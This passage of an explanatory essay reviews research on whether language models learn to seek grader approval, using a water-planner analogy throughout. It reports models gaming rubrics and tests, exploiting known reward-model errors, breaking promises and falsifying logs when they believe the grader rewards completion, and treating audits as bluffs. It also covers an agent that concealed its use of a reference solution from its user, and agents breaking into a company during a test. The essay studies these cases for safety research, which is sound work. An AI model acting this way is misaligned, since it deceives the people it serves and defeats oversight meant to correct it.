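The other recipe in the same study held up. The phrase search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, and stricter grading lowered its average score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The researchers also used a grader from another developer, which had to quote supporting text before it could credit a content criterion. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved on all three sets of questions by this measure:

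| Questions | After the first stage only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 0.582 | 0.673 |
| Research questions | 0.614 | 0.797 |
| Science and technical questions | 0.705 | 0.829 |

The gains therefore did not depend on the training grader accepting empty claims. But the independent grader used the same kind of rubric, so it could have missed a decline in anything the rubric left out, as happened in the medical run. Chandna and colleagues' corrected reading experiment avoids this problem because each question has a correct answer that does not depend on the reward model. Its 23-point accuracy gain is strong evidence that training against a learned evaluator can improve the work itself. The early part of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's overoptimization curves, where both scores rise, also supports this conclusion.

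The gain in the reading experiment seems to come from a better check, since the reward model could compare an argument with the story. A better check can't explain why the two science recipes had different results, because they used the same grader and differed in what the model had learned before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trick only after the model has tried it, and copying complete answers beforehand may have made empty claims common enough for the grader to reward them. The starting share of harmful or empty candidates, $p$ in the arithmetic of blind search, therefore matters in training too, and training can increase it.

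### Concealed flaws and concealed harms

Reviewers missed the wrong answers to reading questions, the faulty programs and the missing derivations, but these flaws harmed nobody. Nobody used the programs, for instance. Even a correct answer can contain a concealed flaw. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the credited answers from various frontier models on hard science problems came from invalid shortcuts, such as guessing an answer and checking that it fits. They did not run a training experiment, so their result doesn't show that approval training caused the shortcuts.

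The clinical study comes closer to measuring harm, since inappropriate medical advice can injure people, but it scored written answers that no patient acted on. In the therapy conversations, the advice was harmful, but the susceptible users were simulated, and some of them asked for encouragement to do something they knew was risky.

The false booking confirmations best fit the definition of a concealed harm, because the user approves the reply without knowing that they have no booking. But the traveller was simulated and the researchers made the booking tool fail every time, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often approved work conceals a harm in actual use.

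## Do language models act on what they believe the grader rewards?

Suppose the water planner starts putting fifty-year simulations in all its summaries. It may be doing this to make the wells last, or because it has learned that the committee now approves plans with long simulations. The committee can't tell which from the plans alone, because both motives produce the same summaries as long as the committee rewards what it wants.

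Developers who train a language model against a grader have the same problem. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that tries to do what the developers intended behaves like one that tries to satisfy the grader. More training of the same kind won't separate them, because both earn the same reward.

The two models behave differently only if they believe that the grader wants something other than what the developers or users want. An experimenter can therefore change a model's belief about its grader, keep the task the same, and see whether the behaviour changes. The model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence. Models sometimes write about their graders unprompted, but Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, and that what it writes often doesn't match what it does next.

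### What counts as reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The paper treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree. A reward-seeking model must have some notion of its grader, and it is more reward-seeking the more its beliefs about the grader's preferences guide its actions. The paper also counts monitors that watch a model in use as graders. The degree can vary with the setting, so a model might be guided little by these beliefs in ordinary chat and a lot in coding tasks that resemble its training.

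A model that exploits its scoring out of habit is therefore not reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model works carefully if it believes that the grader rewards careful work, so it may never exploit anything.

Metagaming, which means reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario in the prompt, is also different from reward-seeking. A metagaming model might reason about its grader and then ignore it, or even act against it. A reward-seeking model doesn't need to metagame if the scenario itself describes what the grader rewards.

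The definition doesn't specify why the model seeks reward. Turner's grader-optimizer has a high evaluation as its goal, but a reward-seeking model may satisfy the grader only to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification. The planner that values full reservoirs would satisfy the committee for this reason. Both kinds of model respond to the grader's wishes while the grader is present, so measuring this response cannot distinguish them.

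### A model that read about its graders' mistakes

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic study, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model that uses information about its evaluator. They first invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, preferring an unidiomatic way of naming variables in Python, and marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

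The researchers then trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents, such as paper abstracts, company memos and blog posts, that mentioned these errors. The model learned about the errors but received no reward for exploiting them. Afterwards it exploited them about as often as before.

In the next stage, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors, first on example responses and then through reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that actually made those 47 errors. They removed every example in which one of the other five could have applied, and those five did not affect the simulated reward model's scores. One of the five was a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

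To measure the result, Marks and colleagues counted how often the model exploited an error when it had the opportunity, such as the share of recipes that contained chocolate. Exploitation of the 47 errors rose, as expected, but so did exploitation of the five that training had never rewarded. Comparing this with other versions of the training shows what was needed:

| Documents about the errors | Reward for exploiting 47 of them | Exploitation of the other five |
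|---|---|---|
| No | No | Baseline |
| Yes | No | Similar to baseline |
| No | Yes | Much lower than with both |
| Yes | Yes | Well above baseline |

The last row suggests that the model learned to do what reward models score highly, and relied on the documents for what that was. Learning 47 rewarded habits would not explain why it ends its poems this way. Training might have made it more likely to add odd flourishes in general, but then the documents should have made little difference.

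A further test used reward-model errors that were new to the model. Its prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered weakness in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with needless code blocks. The trained model often adopted the new behaviour even though the question was about a different article. To check that it wasn't just adopting any preference it read about, the researchers also gave it articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians and academic reviewers. The model responded almost equally to both kinds of article at first, but over the second stage of training it came to respond more strongly to those about reward models.

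The water committee could be vulnerable in the same way. A planner that had learned to exploit some gaps in the committee's review might exploit another after reading about it in an auditor's report, even if no vote had ever rewarded it. Checking the planner only for tricks that past votes encouraged would miss the new one.

Marks and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, to look for signs that the model represented reward models internally. Two features linked to reward-model errors were active on more than 90% of the markers that open the model's reply in ordinary chats. This suggests that the model represented the errors even in unrelated conversations. The causal evidence is mixed, because strengthening such features sometimes made the behaviour less likely.

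The study's main experiment shows how hard it is to recognise this kind of model from outside. The researchers also trained the model to hide its objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the training data, found the invented documents and identified the objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed. It noticed strange behaviours but couldn't rule out that training had taught the model each of them directly.

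Several of the same researchers later repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from another developer, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The new model also exploited the five held-out errors more often. A version that only learned to copy high-scoring responses did not generalise in this way. High-scoring responses alone may therefore teach the behaviours but not the rule behind them, although both stages of training seem to have contributed in the original study.

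Neither study shows that ordinary training produces such models. The researchers gave the models facts about their evaluator, made exploiting those facts advantageous, and picked errors that were easy to describe. The experiments show that a language model that is given such facts can act on them in ways that nobody rewarded.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To find out whether a model from a real training run behaves like this, experimenters have to change its beliefs without first training it to exploit graders. The easiest way is to describe a grader's preferences in the prompt, which sometimes works. In one test, the prompt asked for a random odd number but included a block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. A checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a version saved late in training) reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

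But a capable model may suspect that such a prompt is a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model reasoned that it should side with the user because the real graders would reward that. This kind of test would count the model as loyal to the user even though its reasoning was about graders. The researchers picked these transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts don't show how common either reaction is.

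Højmark and colleagues therefore instil the belief through training, as Marks and colleagues did. They use synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on invented texts, such as articles, memos and manuals, that treat some claim as fact. The texts describe only what various authorities prefer and never show an AI system acting on those preferences, because the model might simply imitate that behaviour.

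The first experiments used coding style choices in which neither option is more correct. A Python program can build a list in a single expression, called a list comprehension, or step by step in a loop. It can put text in single or double quotation marks, and it can catch errors and continue or stop when one occurs. In the documents, an OpenAI grader might give higher scores to comprehensions, or the company's leadership might insist on loops.

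Teaching a model one authority's preference did not show whether the model was trying to please that authority. When the researchers tried this on models they had trained to please a known authority, the models changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that a fictional European law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must want the company to follow the law, and wrote comprehensions. The paper calls this belief transfer. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might follow the grader's preference because it infers that users share it.

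The solution is to make the authorities disagree. One copy of the model learns that the grader, $G$, prefers a feature $f$ and that the developer, $D$, prefers the opposite, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of a copy's programs that show the feature, the gap in the grader's favour is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader more than with the developer. The researchers also compare the grader with users and with the fictional European law, which serves as a control because a model has little reason to take it into account when writing code. They match the amount of text for each authority, using about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens per side.

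The difference between two raw rates can be misleading when a feature is very common or very rare, because the rate has little room to change. For most comparisons, the paper therefore converts each rate to log-odds, $\operatorname{logit} R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting.

A simple model shows what the gap captures. Suppose the log-odds of using comprehensions are

$$b + w_G\,g + w_D\,d,$$

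where $b$ is the model's ordinary habit, $g$ is $+1$ if it believes that the grader prefers comprehensions and $-1$ if it believes the opposite, and $d$ does the same for the developer. The weights $w_G$ and $w_D$ say how much each preference matters to the model. The first copy has $g=1$ and $d=-1$, and the second has the signs reversed, so the gap is

$$\Delta = (b + w_G - w_D) - (b - w_G + w_D) = 2(w_G - w_D).$$

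The habit cancels out, leaving the grader's influence relative to the developer's. If the documents described only the grader, a model that fully assumed the developer agreed would have a gap of $2(w_G + w_D)$, so a model influenced only by the developer could produce the same gap as a reward-seeking one.

A gap of zero is also ambiguous under this formula, because the model could be ignoring both authorities or giving them equal weight. A large positive gap shows only that the grader has more influence than the other authority in the experiment, and an authority that wasn't tested might matter more than the grader.

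### Tests on models with known targets

Nobody knows in advance whom an ordinary model is trying to please, so Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models where they knew the answer. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. When the grader-pleasing version had to choose between the grader and users on comprehensions, it favoured the grader by 81 percentage points.

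The method did less well with the user-pleasing version. On three longer or more complicated coding tests, this version leaned slightly towards the grader when grader and user disagreed. The researchers attribute this to the version's training, noting that gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader beforehand and that training moved the gap towards the user on all four tests. This is plausible, but it makes a single gap harder to interpret than a change in the gap. An unintended difference between the two sets of documents could shift any single measurement towards the grader, but it would affect measurements before and after training about equally.

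The next test used versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately trained on coding tasks with automated tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. If reward hacking goes together with a general concern for the grader, these versions should have larger gaps than the originals.

They did. On the short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions across the grader's three opponents rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The other two style choices followed the same trend on these tasks. Redwood already had the impression that its gpt-oss-120b version had learned reward hacking more strongly, which is consistent with the larger rise.

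The cheating models had learned to edit test files, which were not mentioned in the documents. A narrow habit of editing those files would not explain why a model changed its quotation marks after learning that a grader preferred the other kind. The result suggests that training on a specific exploit also made the models more responsive to graders in general. The increase was less consistent on the other coding tests. On one of them, Kimi's gaps were small or negative, with wide margins of error.

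### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two opposite sets of beliefs.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over each of the other authorities grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest (the estimated probability of an increase rounds to 1). Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more willing to follow anyone the documents described. The trend varied across tests, and on a coding task with a moral dilemma, the probability that the grader had gained on the user was only 0.17.

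Because quotation marks matter little, the researchers also tested honesty. One set of documents taught the model that the grader rewards completing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set taught the reverse. The model then worked on a programming task that it could finish only with a restricted editing tool. To get access to the tool, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use it, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise.

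| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The log-odds follow from the published rates, each based on about 300 attempts. In a second test, the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

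The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion did not make it more dishonest. The fall to 9% is more striking, because reading about the grader should not have removed a mere habit of finishing coding tasks by any available means. The early checkpoint became more honest after reading either set of documents, perhaps because, as the researchers suggest, both sets contained so much about honesty and promises.

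The model that kept its promise 91% of the time was also following the grader. According to its documents, the leadership wanted the task completed, but it sided with the grader. This copy would have scored well on an honesty test, but it would have behaved well only as long as it held the same belief about the grader. Similarly, the committee might find that its planner reports every late harm, when the planner does so only because it thinks the members reward such reports.

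### Other explanations for the rise

The grader's growing advantage could also come from differences in how the checkpoints handle the documents. Among the longest pieces of reasoning on ten of the tests, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% at the earlier checkpoint to 11% at the late one. A model that recalls more of what it read will respond to it more, even if it is no more inclined to please graders than before.

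Højmark and colleagues checked this by keeping only the attempts in which the model's reasoning recalled at least one authority's preference correctly and none incorrectly. The grader's advantage over each opponent still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 in each case. But on those ten tests, the filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts, and on several it left none, so this result rests on little data.

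The filter also leaves a gap in the argument about belief transfer, because an attempt passes if the model recalls just one of the two preferences. In one published example, the late checkpoint remembered that the grader likes single quotation marks but did not mention that the leadership prefers double ones. A model that recalls only the grader's preference faces no conflict and may assume that everyone else agrees. The two-sided design rules out this explanation only when the model recalls both preferences. The problem is somewhat less serious in the honesty experiment, although the evidence is again a transcript that the researchers chose. In it, the model recalls that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures, considers how the grader would mark the attempt, and breaks its promise.

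Training could also have changed how believable the model found the documents. A model with a lot of practice on coding graders might easily believe that they check quotation marks, but doubt that a company's executives care about them. When the researchers asked the checkpoints to rate the documents' realism, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for every authority, which doesn't suggest a bias towards the grader. They treat this as weak evidence because a model's stated rating may not reflect how much training has changed its beliefs.

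The late checkpoint may also associate code more strongly with graders than with users or executives. Comparing the grader with Python's official style guide would test this, but the researchers have not yet done so. They point out that the grader's advantage also grew on tasks built around moral conflicts, although these tasks also required writing code.

Chance differences between training runs are less of a worry. Each published rate comes from a single finetuned copy, but when the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates stayed between 82% and 86%. The five runs shared most of their documents and used an earlier version of the method, so the real variation is probably larger, but it would have to be far larger to produce the late checkpoint's 78-point difference in broken promises.

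### How far the results reach

The o3 results come from one training run, and none of the four checkpoints had gone through safety training. Such training might reduce reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues worry that it might instead teach a model that graders reward good behaviour in certain situations, which would improve its conduct there without removing the reward-seeking. Their experiments don't settle this. The original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released to the public, also favoured the grader, but that is a single measurement, and differences between documents can distort measurements of this kind.

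The tasks were mostly short pieces of programming. The researchers chose coding because reward-seeking was most likely to appear there, since developers apply a lot of reinforcement learning to coding and unit tests make it obvious that the work is being graded. A planner that spends weeks on a water supply might think about its reviewers more or less than these models did. Instilled beliefs are also harder to measure in complicated tasks like that one, because models often fail to use a belief there even if they can state it when asked.

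Finding a grader's blind spots also takes more than acting on its known preferences. The documents told the models exactly what the grader liked, and following that preference took no planning. To exploit the committee's blind spot for groundwater, a planner would have to work out for itself that the members overlook late damage, then find a design that takes advantage of this. The o3 checkpoints were willing to side with the grader, but the experiment did not test whether they could discover its mistakes.

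The method may also stop working as models improve. A model that recognised the documents as fabricated could keep its old beliefs, or could hide its preferences because it understood the experiment's purpose. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably. If the method found no gap in a new model, they could not easily tell whether the model was indifferent to graders or had not believed the documents.

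## How common is reasoning about graders, and is it planning or habit?

Højmark and colleagues showed that o3 sided with its grader more strongly as its training went on, but their method doesn't measure how often a model thinks about graders while it works. To measure that, researchers have searched the reasoning that models write before they answer. They have also examined models' internal activity, which can show signs that a model is thinking about a grader even when its written reasoning never mentions one.

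### Graders in written reasoning

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) searched o3's written reasoning at several points in its capabilities training, before OpenAI had given it any safety training. They used an automated monitor to flag samples that contained metagaming, which is reasoning about outside feedback or oversight. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by choosing a move based on knowledge their character doesn't have.

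Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the feedback or never decides whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. In one test, the model answered a survey in private and then had to give a copy of its answers to an "AI Safety Review Board". It considered whether a hidden evaluation would compare the two sets of answers and penalise any changes. In a coding test, it considered which hidden tests might run after it submitted its work.

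The share of samples with metagaming rose during training, both on alignment tests, which check for misconduct such as falsifying records, and on OpenAI's internal sets of hard engineering tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report an increase in more recent training runs.

They also tracked a narrower measure, how often the model said it might be in an alignment test. On alignment tests this share rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model had not trained on such tests. On the engineering tasks it stayed at zero throughout, so metagaming there must have grown through other thoughts about grading and oversight.

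The rise seems to have happened because the model became more inclined to think about tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain it. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming increased steadily while its reasoning stayed about the same length. The model had not become much better at recognising tests either. When OpenAI asked it afterwards to tell test transcripts from real ones, it did not do significantly better than before.

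This inclination depended on the stakes. In a question-answering test, the prompt stated that the model was being evaluated. One version added that scoring above a threshold would block the model's release, and the other that scoring below it would. Reasoning about the evaluation grew significantly over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. If this reasoning were just a stock phrase that the model attached to anything resembling a test, it would have become more common in both versions.

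Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" also increasingly referred to oversight or scoring outside the scenario. Noticing this took extensive manual reading. A search for "grader" and "reward" would have missed these passages.

Critics have objected that nobody can say exactly where a scenario ends. If someone asks the water planner for a summary that will help the committee decide, thinking about what the members look for is part of the job. If the request is only to summarise the plan, the same thoughts might count as metagaming, although the person asking may well have wanted the planner to consider its readers. Defenders concede that the concept is loose but point to clear cases, such as a model that decides not to break a rule because of a monitor that nobody has mentioned. The objection makes any single rate hard to interpret, but it matters less for the rise over training,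 because the monitor judged the early and late checkpoints on the same prompts.

Metagaming is also a poor predictor of how a model will behave. On the survey test, the model reasoned more and more about oversight and what might earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training tasks over the same period.

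### What later training changed

Before releasing o3, OpenAI gave it further training, including safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the released model and found very different changes from one test to another:

| Test | Stated metagaming, late checkpoint | Stated metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released model |
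|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task that cannot be completed | 62.1% | 58.3% | not listed | not listed |
| Log that the model could falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Questions where a high score blocks release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The result for the log looks like a clear success, but a fall in stated reasoning has two possible causes. Let $m$ be the share of samples in which the model metagames and $v$ the share of those in which it writes this down clearly enough for the monitor to notice. The monitor measures only the product,

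$$s = m \cdot v.$$

If the late checkpoint wrote down all of its metagaming ($v = 1$), then $m$ was 54.9%. In that case, the released model's 2.7% could mean either that $m$ fell to 2.7% or that the model metagames as often as before but now writes it down only about one time in twenty.

The drop in falsified logs is consistent with both explanations. A model that had come to care about accurate records would stop falsifying them, and so would a model that silently expected a grader to punish falsification. The late o3 checkpoint in the belief experiments behaved like the second model when it kept its promise because it had read that graders reward honesty. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to distinguish the two explanations.

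They also explain why safety training might leave metagaming in place. A model can get through the training by working out what each exercise rewards, without reasoning about what is good for the user. If it guesses wrong, correcting the guess may be easier than starting to reason as the developers intended. Training directly against the written reasoning may also just teach the model to leave out the incriminating part.

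In real use, stated metagaming is rare. OpenAI ran a monitor on samples of recent traffic and had people check what it flagged. They confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of model turns in ChatGPT. The two rates involve different models and different units. If ChatGPT conversations had ten model turns each and the confirmed turns were spread evenly, about 0.3% of conversations would contain one.

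These rates are best read as lower limits because they leave out anything the models didn't write down or the monitor missed. Still, they are far lower than any rate of stated metagaming in the table. Most real requests don't involve a conflict between the task and someone's oversight of it, while the tests deliberately create such conflicts.

### Graders in the model's internal activity

In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic tried to measure a model's unstated awareness of graders with a natural language autoencoder. This tool compresses the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a token, into a short English description from which it can approximately rebuild them. The part that writes the description is called the verbalizer.

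Anthropic's researchers sampled 50 random tokens from the model's own text in each coding episode, used the tool to describe the activations at those tokens, and had a grader check the descriptions for mentions of grading. Claude then read the descriptions with a summary of the episode and made the final judgment. It classed the awareness as nominal if the descriptions only mentioned that a grader existed, and as exploitative if they indicated that the model was considering how a grader would interpret its actions.

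The second reading is needed because the tool's output sometimes includes made-up details. If it wrongly mentions a grader for 1 token in 100, the chance of at least one false mention in 50 independent tokens is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. Sampling can also miss real cases. If 1 token in 100 carried a real sign of the grader, a sample of 50 would include none of them about 61% of the time.

Most of the awareness the researchers found was nominal, and almost none of it appeared in the model's written reasoning. It was concentrated in environments that Anthropic had classed as high-risk because a model could exploit the language model grading it, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarised the card, puts hidden awareness at about 24% of training episodes in these environments, with 6% exploitative. These figures are second-hand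 and give at most a rough idea of the scale.

One example from elsewhere in the card shows what the tool can add. A coding agent was working in a project whose stored history contained the finished reference solution, and the task did not forbid looking at it. The agent used the solution, and when it made a choice that matched it, its written reasoning justified the choice as sensible engineering. The tool's description at that point referred to reasoning that had to look like good practice and not just like matching the grader. The agent's final report to the user did not mention the reference solution.

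Anthropic warns against reading such descriptions as the model's thoughts. They show that the model associates its situation with certain ideas, which is weaker than showing that it reasons about those ideas or acts on them. The researchers therefore checked the results with a simpler method. They gave the model pairs of short prompts, one saying that an assistant was writing code and the other adding that a language model would grade its style. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction, $v$, that should correspond to being graded. For a token with activations $h$, and with $\bar{h}$ as the average over all tokens, the similarity is

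$$\frac{(h-\bar{h})\cdot v}{\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

This similarity was higher in the high-risk environments than in the others, and within the high-risk environments it was higher in episodes that the first method had marked as grader-aware. This agreement makes it unlikely that the verbalizer invented the whole pattern. Sparse autoencoders, which Marks and colleagues had used to find signs of reward models inside their trained model, did not work for this purpose.

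Grader awareness also grew over training in the high-risk environments, with nominal awareness growing more than exploitative awareness. A separate monitor checked the written reasoning for references to instructions that the task did not contain, and its count also rose. But it flagged far fewer episodes than the verbalizer did, which suggests that counts based on written reasoning, including OpenAI's, could be much too low.

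Anthropic ran these analyses on a version of the model that differs from the final Mythos 5 in ways that could significantly change the results. The researchers are not confident that the growth they saw is representative of the released model's training.

Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on unspoken grader awareness. The September update, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, returns to what the model writes down. During training, Mythos 5.1 mentioned its grader more often in agentic coding tasks than in alignment exercises, and about as often as Claude Opus 5 did on matched coding tasks. Yet its rate of successful cheating in training was at or near the lowest of any recent Claude model, so a model can mention its grader often without often exploiting it.

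### Suppressing the idea of a grader

The measurements so far show only that the model represents the grader. Anthropic tested whether this representation affects behaviour by suppressing it with steering, which shifts the model's activations along a chosen direction as it runs. The researchers built three directions from prompts about being graded or exploiting a judge, and a fourth, for comparison, from two sentences about a train arriving at a station and leaving it. They kept the shifts weak enough to barely reduce output quality.

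When the researchers suppressed the idea of a grader in the model, it showed less of some behaviours that its graders reward, mainly habits of presentation such as marking minor decisions as judgement calls or drawing attention to its own good conduct. Anthropic calls the effects primarily superficial and says the habits are not obviously desirable. The researchers saw no egregious increase in misaligned tendencies. They did not test whether strengthening the idea of a grader would make the model cheat more.

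The same representations were less active in real use than in the high-risk training environments. Some conduct that graders reward in training may therefore fail to carry over to users. This hardly matters for a few verbal habits, but presentation matters more when a reviewer sees little else. A water planner that had learned to stress its candour in its summaries might win more trust from the committee than its plans warrant.

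Steering doesn't show that the model plans around its grader, because training could have taught it a simple rule, such as "when someone is grading, mention your honesty". Suppressing the idea of a grader would switch this rule off even if the model had never inferred what the particular grader wanted. To detect planning, a test has to change the model's beliefs about what the grader wants, as Højmark and colleagues' test did.

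### Following a hint about reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a very small test of this kind on o3. The prompt tells the model which sort of number to output, but a hint elsewhere in the prompt indicates that the model will be rewarded for an odd number, which violates the instruction. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released model.

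Parts of the result look like flexible pursuit of reward. Over training, the model followed the hint more and more often when the field was labelled "score" or "grade", but not when it was labelled as a cost or a loss, so it was responding to what the label meant. The researchers also wrote the hint in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language. By the end of capabilities training, the model decoded the hint by reasoning alone and followed it.

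Other parts of the behaviour look more like a compulsion. Telling the model that following the hint would be misaligned, and that nobody wanted it to, did not fully stop the behaviour. The model responded a little when the prompt said some percentage of answers would be audited, but it still sometimes followed the hint when an audit was almost certain. In another variant, the prompt said a person would read the reasoning behind every answer that broke the instructions. The model sometimes decided this was a bluff, because there would be too much data for anyone to review.

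However, a model that ignores an announced audit may still be planning rather than acting from habit. The announcements named no penalty, so a model that cared only about the reward for this one answer might lose nothing by being caught, in which case even a high chance of detection wouldn't deter it.

In the discussion under the post, one participant argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim would avoid such an obvious trick because it would expose the model, so this model was probably just pursuing a high reward on the current task. Someone replied that capabilities training had given the model no reason to avoid looking misaligned, so a model with a longer-term aim might take the reward too. The test can't distinguish between these motives, and the model's reasoning is so long and tangled that it can be interpreted in almost any way.

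### The dispute over habit and pursuit

In the summer of 2026, researchers and users of the newest models argued over how to interpret these findings. Some, including people who worked on the measurements, think models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. Others agree that this happens in some settings, but think most of the bad behaviour users see is habit left over from training, which persists even where it no longer earns reward.

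The two views make different predictions about what happens when the situation changes:

| Change | Fixed habit | Pursuit of the grader's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns that the grader prefers the opposite | The behaviour stays the same | The behaviour reverses |
| A user explains that a habit annoys them | The habit continues | The habit stops, if the model expects the grader to side with the user |
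| The usual trick fails | The model repeats it | The model looks for another way |
| Nothing suggests that anyone is keeping score | The habit continues wherever its trigger appears | The behaviour fades |

On the first prediction, the experiments with opposite beliefs favour the pursuit explanation, because the late o3 checkpoint's behaviour matched what it had read about the grader. People who stress reflexes accept this result.

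Its own best evidence concerns the second prediction. Users report that a model can agree that one of its stock phrases irritates them, explain accurately why it doesn't work on them, and then use it again. A system trying to please the user would stop, and so would one trying to convince a judge that the user was pleased, at least if the judge could read the complaint. But a model might keep using the phrase because it believes its grader likes it, whatever the user says. User complaints are therefore a weaker test than directly changing the model's beliefs about the grader.

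A break-in in July 2026 bears on the third prediction. OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of their cyber skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to focus mainly on how the test's scorer worked. Repeating one learned trick would hardly be enough for such a complex break-in, and those who stress reflexes don't claim it was.

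Most of the disagreement is about the fourth prediction. Those who stress reflexes argue that a model that looked for a grader in every task would be close to useless, since it would waste most of its effort on scores that don't exist. Yet they rely on these models every day for work such as software design and rarely see them cheat. They suggest that a model pursues scores aggressively when a task resembles its training, with a clear goal and a result a program could grade, and stops when talking with a person.

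Those on the other side reply that many users do see models cheat in everyday coding. They are also not surprised that models do good work on tasks no program can mark, because developers train on such tasks too, using rubrics and language models as graders. The easiest way to satisfy a broad rubric may be to do what a user would want, so a model could always be trying to get a high grade and still look helpful.

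An experiment by Anthropic, also reported in August 2026, suggests that a model's pursuit of reward can be flexible yet limited to certain settings. The company trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The model then appeared to do whatever it believed would score well on the current task, even when this was harmful or deceptive. It appeared to behave well when nothing suggested a reward or a grade. Anthropic deliberately trained the model this way to see what would happen, so the experiment doesn't show how far ordinary training goes in the same direction.

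In everyday experience, tasks that look graded also tend to be long runs in which the model works alone, while ordinary use often consists of short exchanges with a person who corrects mistakes. Some users who give models long, difficult tasks with little supervision report much more cheating. The length, the difficulty or the lack of supervision might explain this just as well as any sign that the task is scored.

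There is no sharp line between planning and habit. Anthropic found that some computer-use environments had accidentally rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing credentials during training, and that the guessing then spread to other computer-use environments. This could be a habit with a broad trigger or the beginning of a general search for whatever gets the task marked as done. As developers train on more varied tasks, a model may pick up so many habits, each with its own trigger, that it adapts almost as well as it would by planning.

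The difference still matters to a reviewer, because a habit forms without planning. Training tries many behaviours and keeps those that score well, and this selection stops when training ends. If the water planner has only a habit of drawing flat five-year charts, auditors can measure how often the habit misleads the committee, and that rate will hold until the next round of training as long as the planner's tasks stay similar. The habit also reflects the mistakes of whatever graded the planner in training, so it will mislead the committee only where the members make the same mistakes.

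A planner that seeks its reviewers' approval keeps choosing plans to suit them after training ends, so an audit of its past plans is weak evidence of what it will produce once the reviewers want something else. The o3 experiments show that a model can adjust in this way when told what the grader prefers. Anthropic's measurements of exploitative awareness suggest that models sometimes consider how a grader will read their work without being told to, but the effects Anthropic has traced to this awareness so far are mostly stylistic.

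## Would planners that model their reviewers make hidden harms the norm?

A water planner that seeks approval and keeps adjusting to what its committee wants could exploit what the members overlook in plan after plan. In the strongest version of this worry, hidden harms become the norm, meaning that more than half of approved plans contain one.

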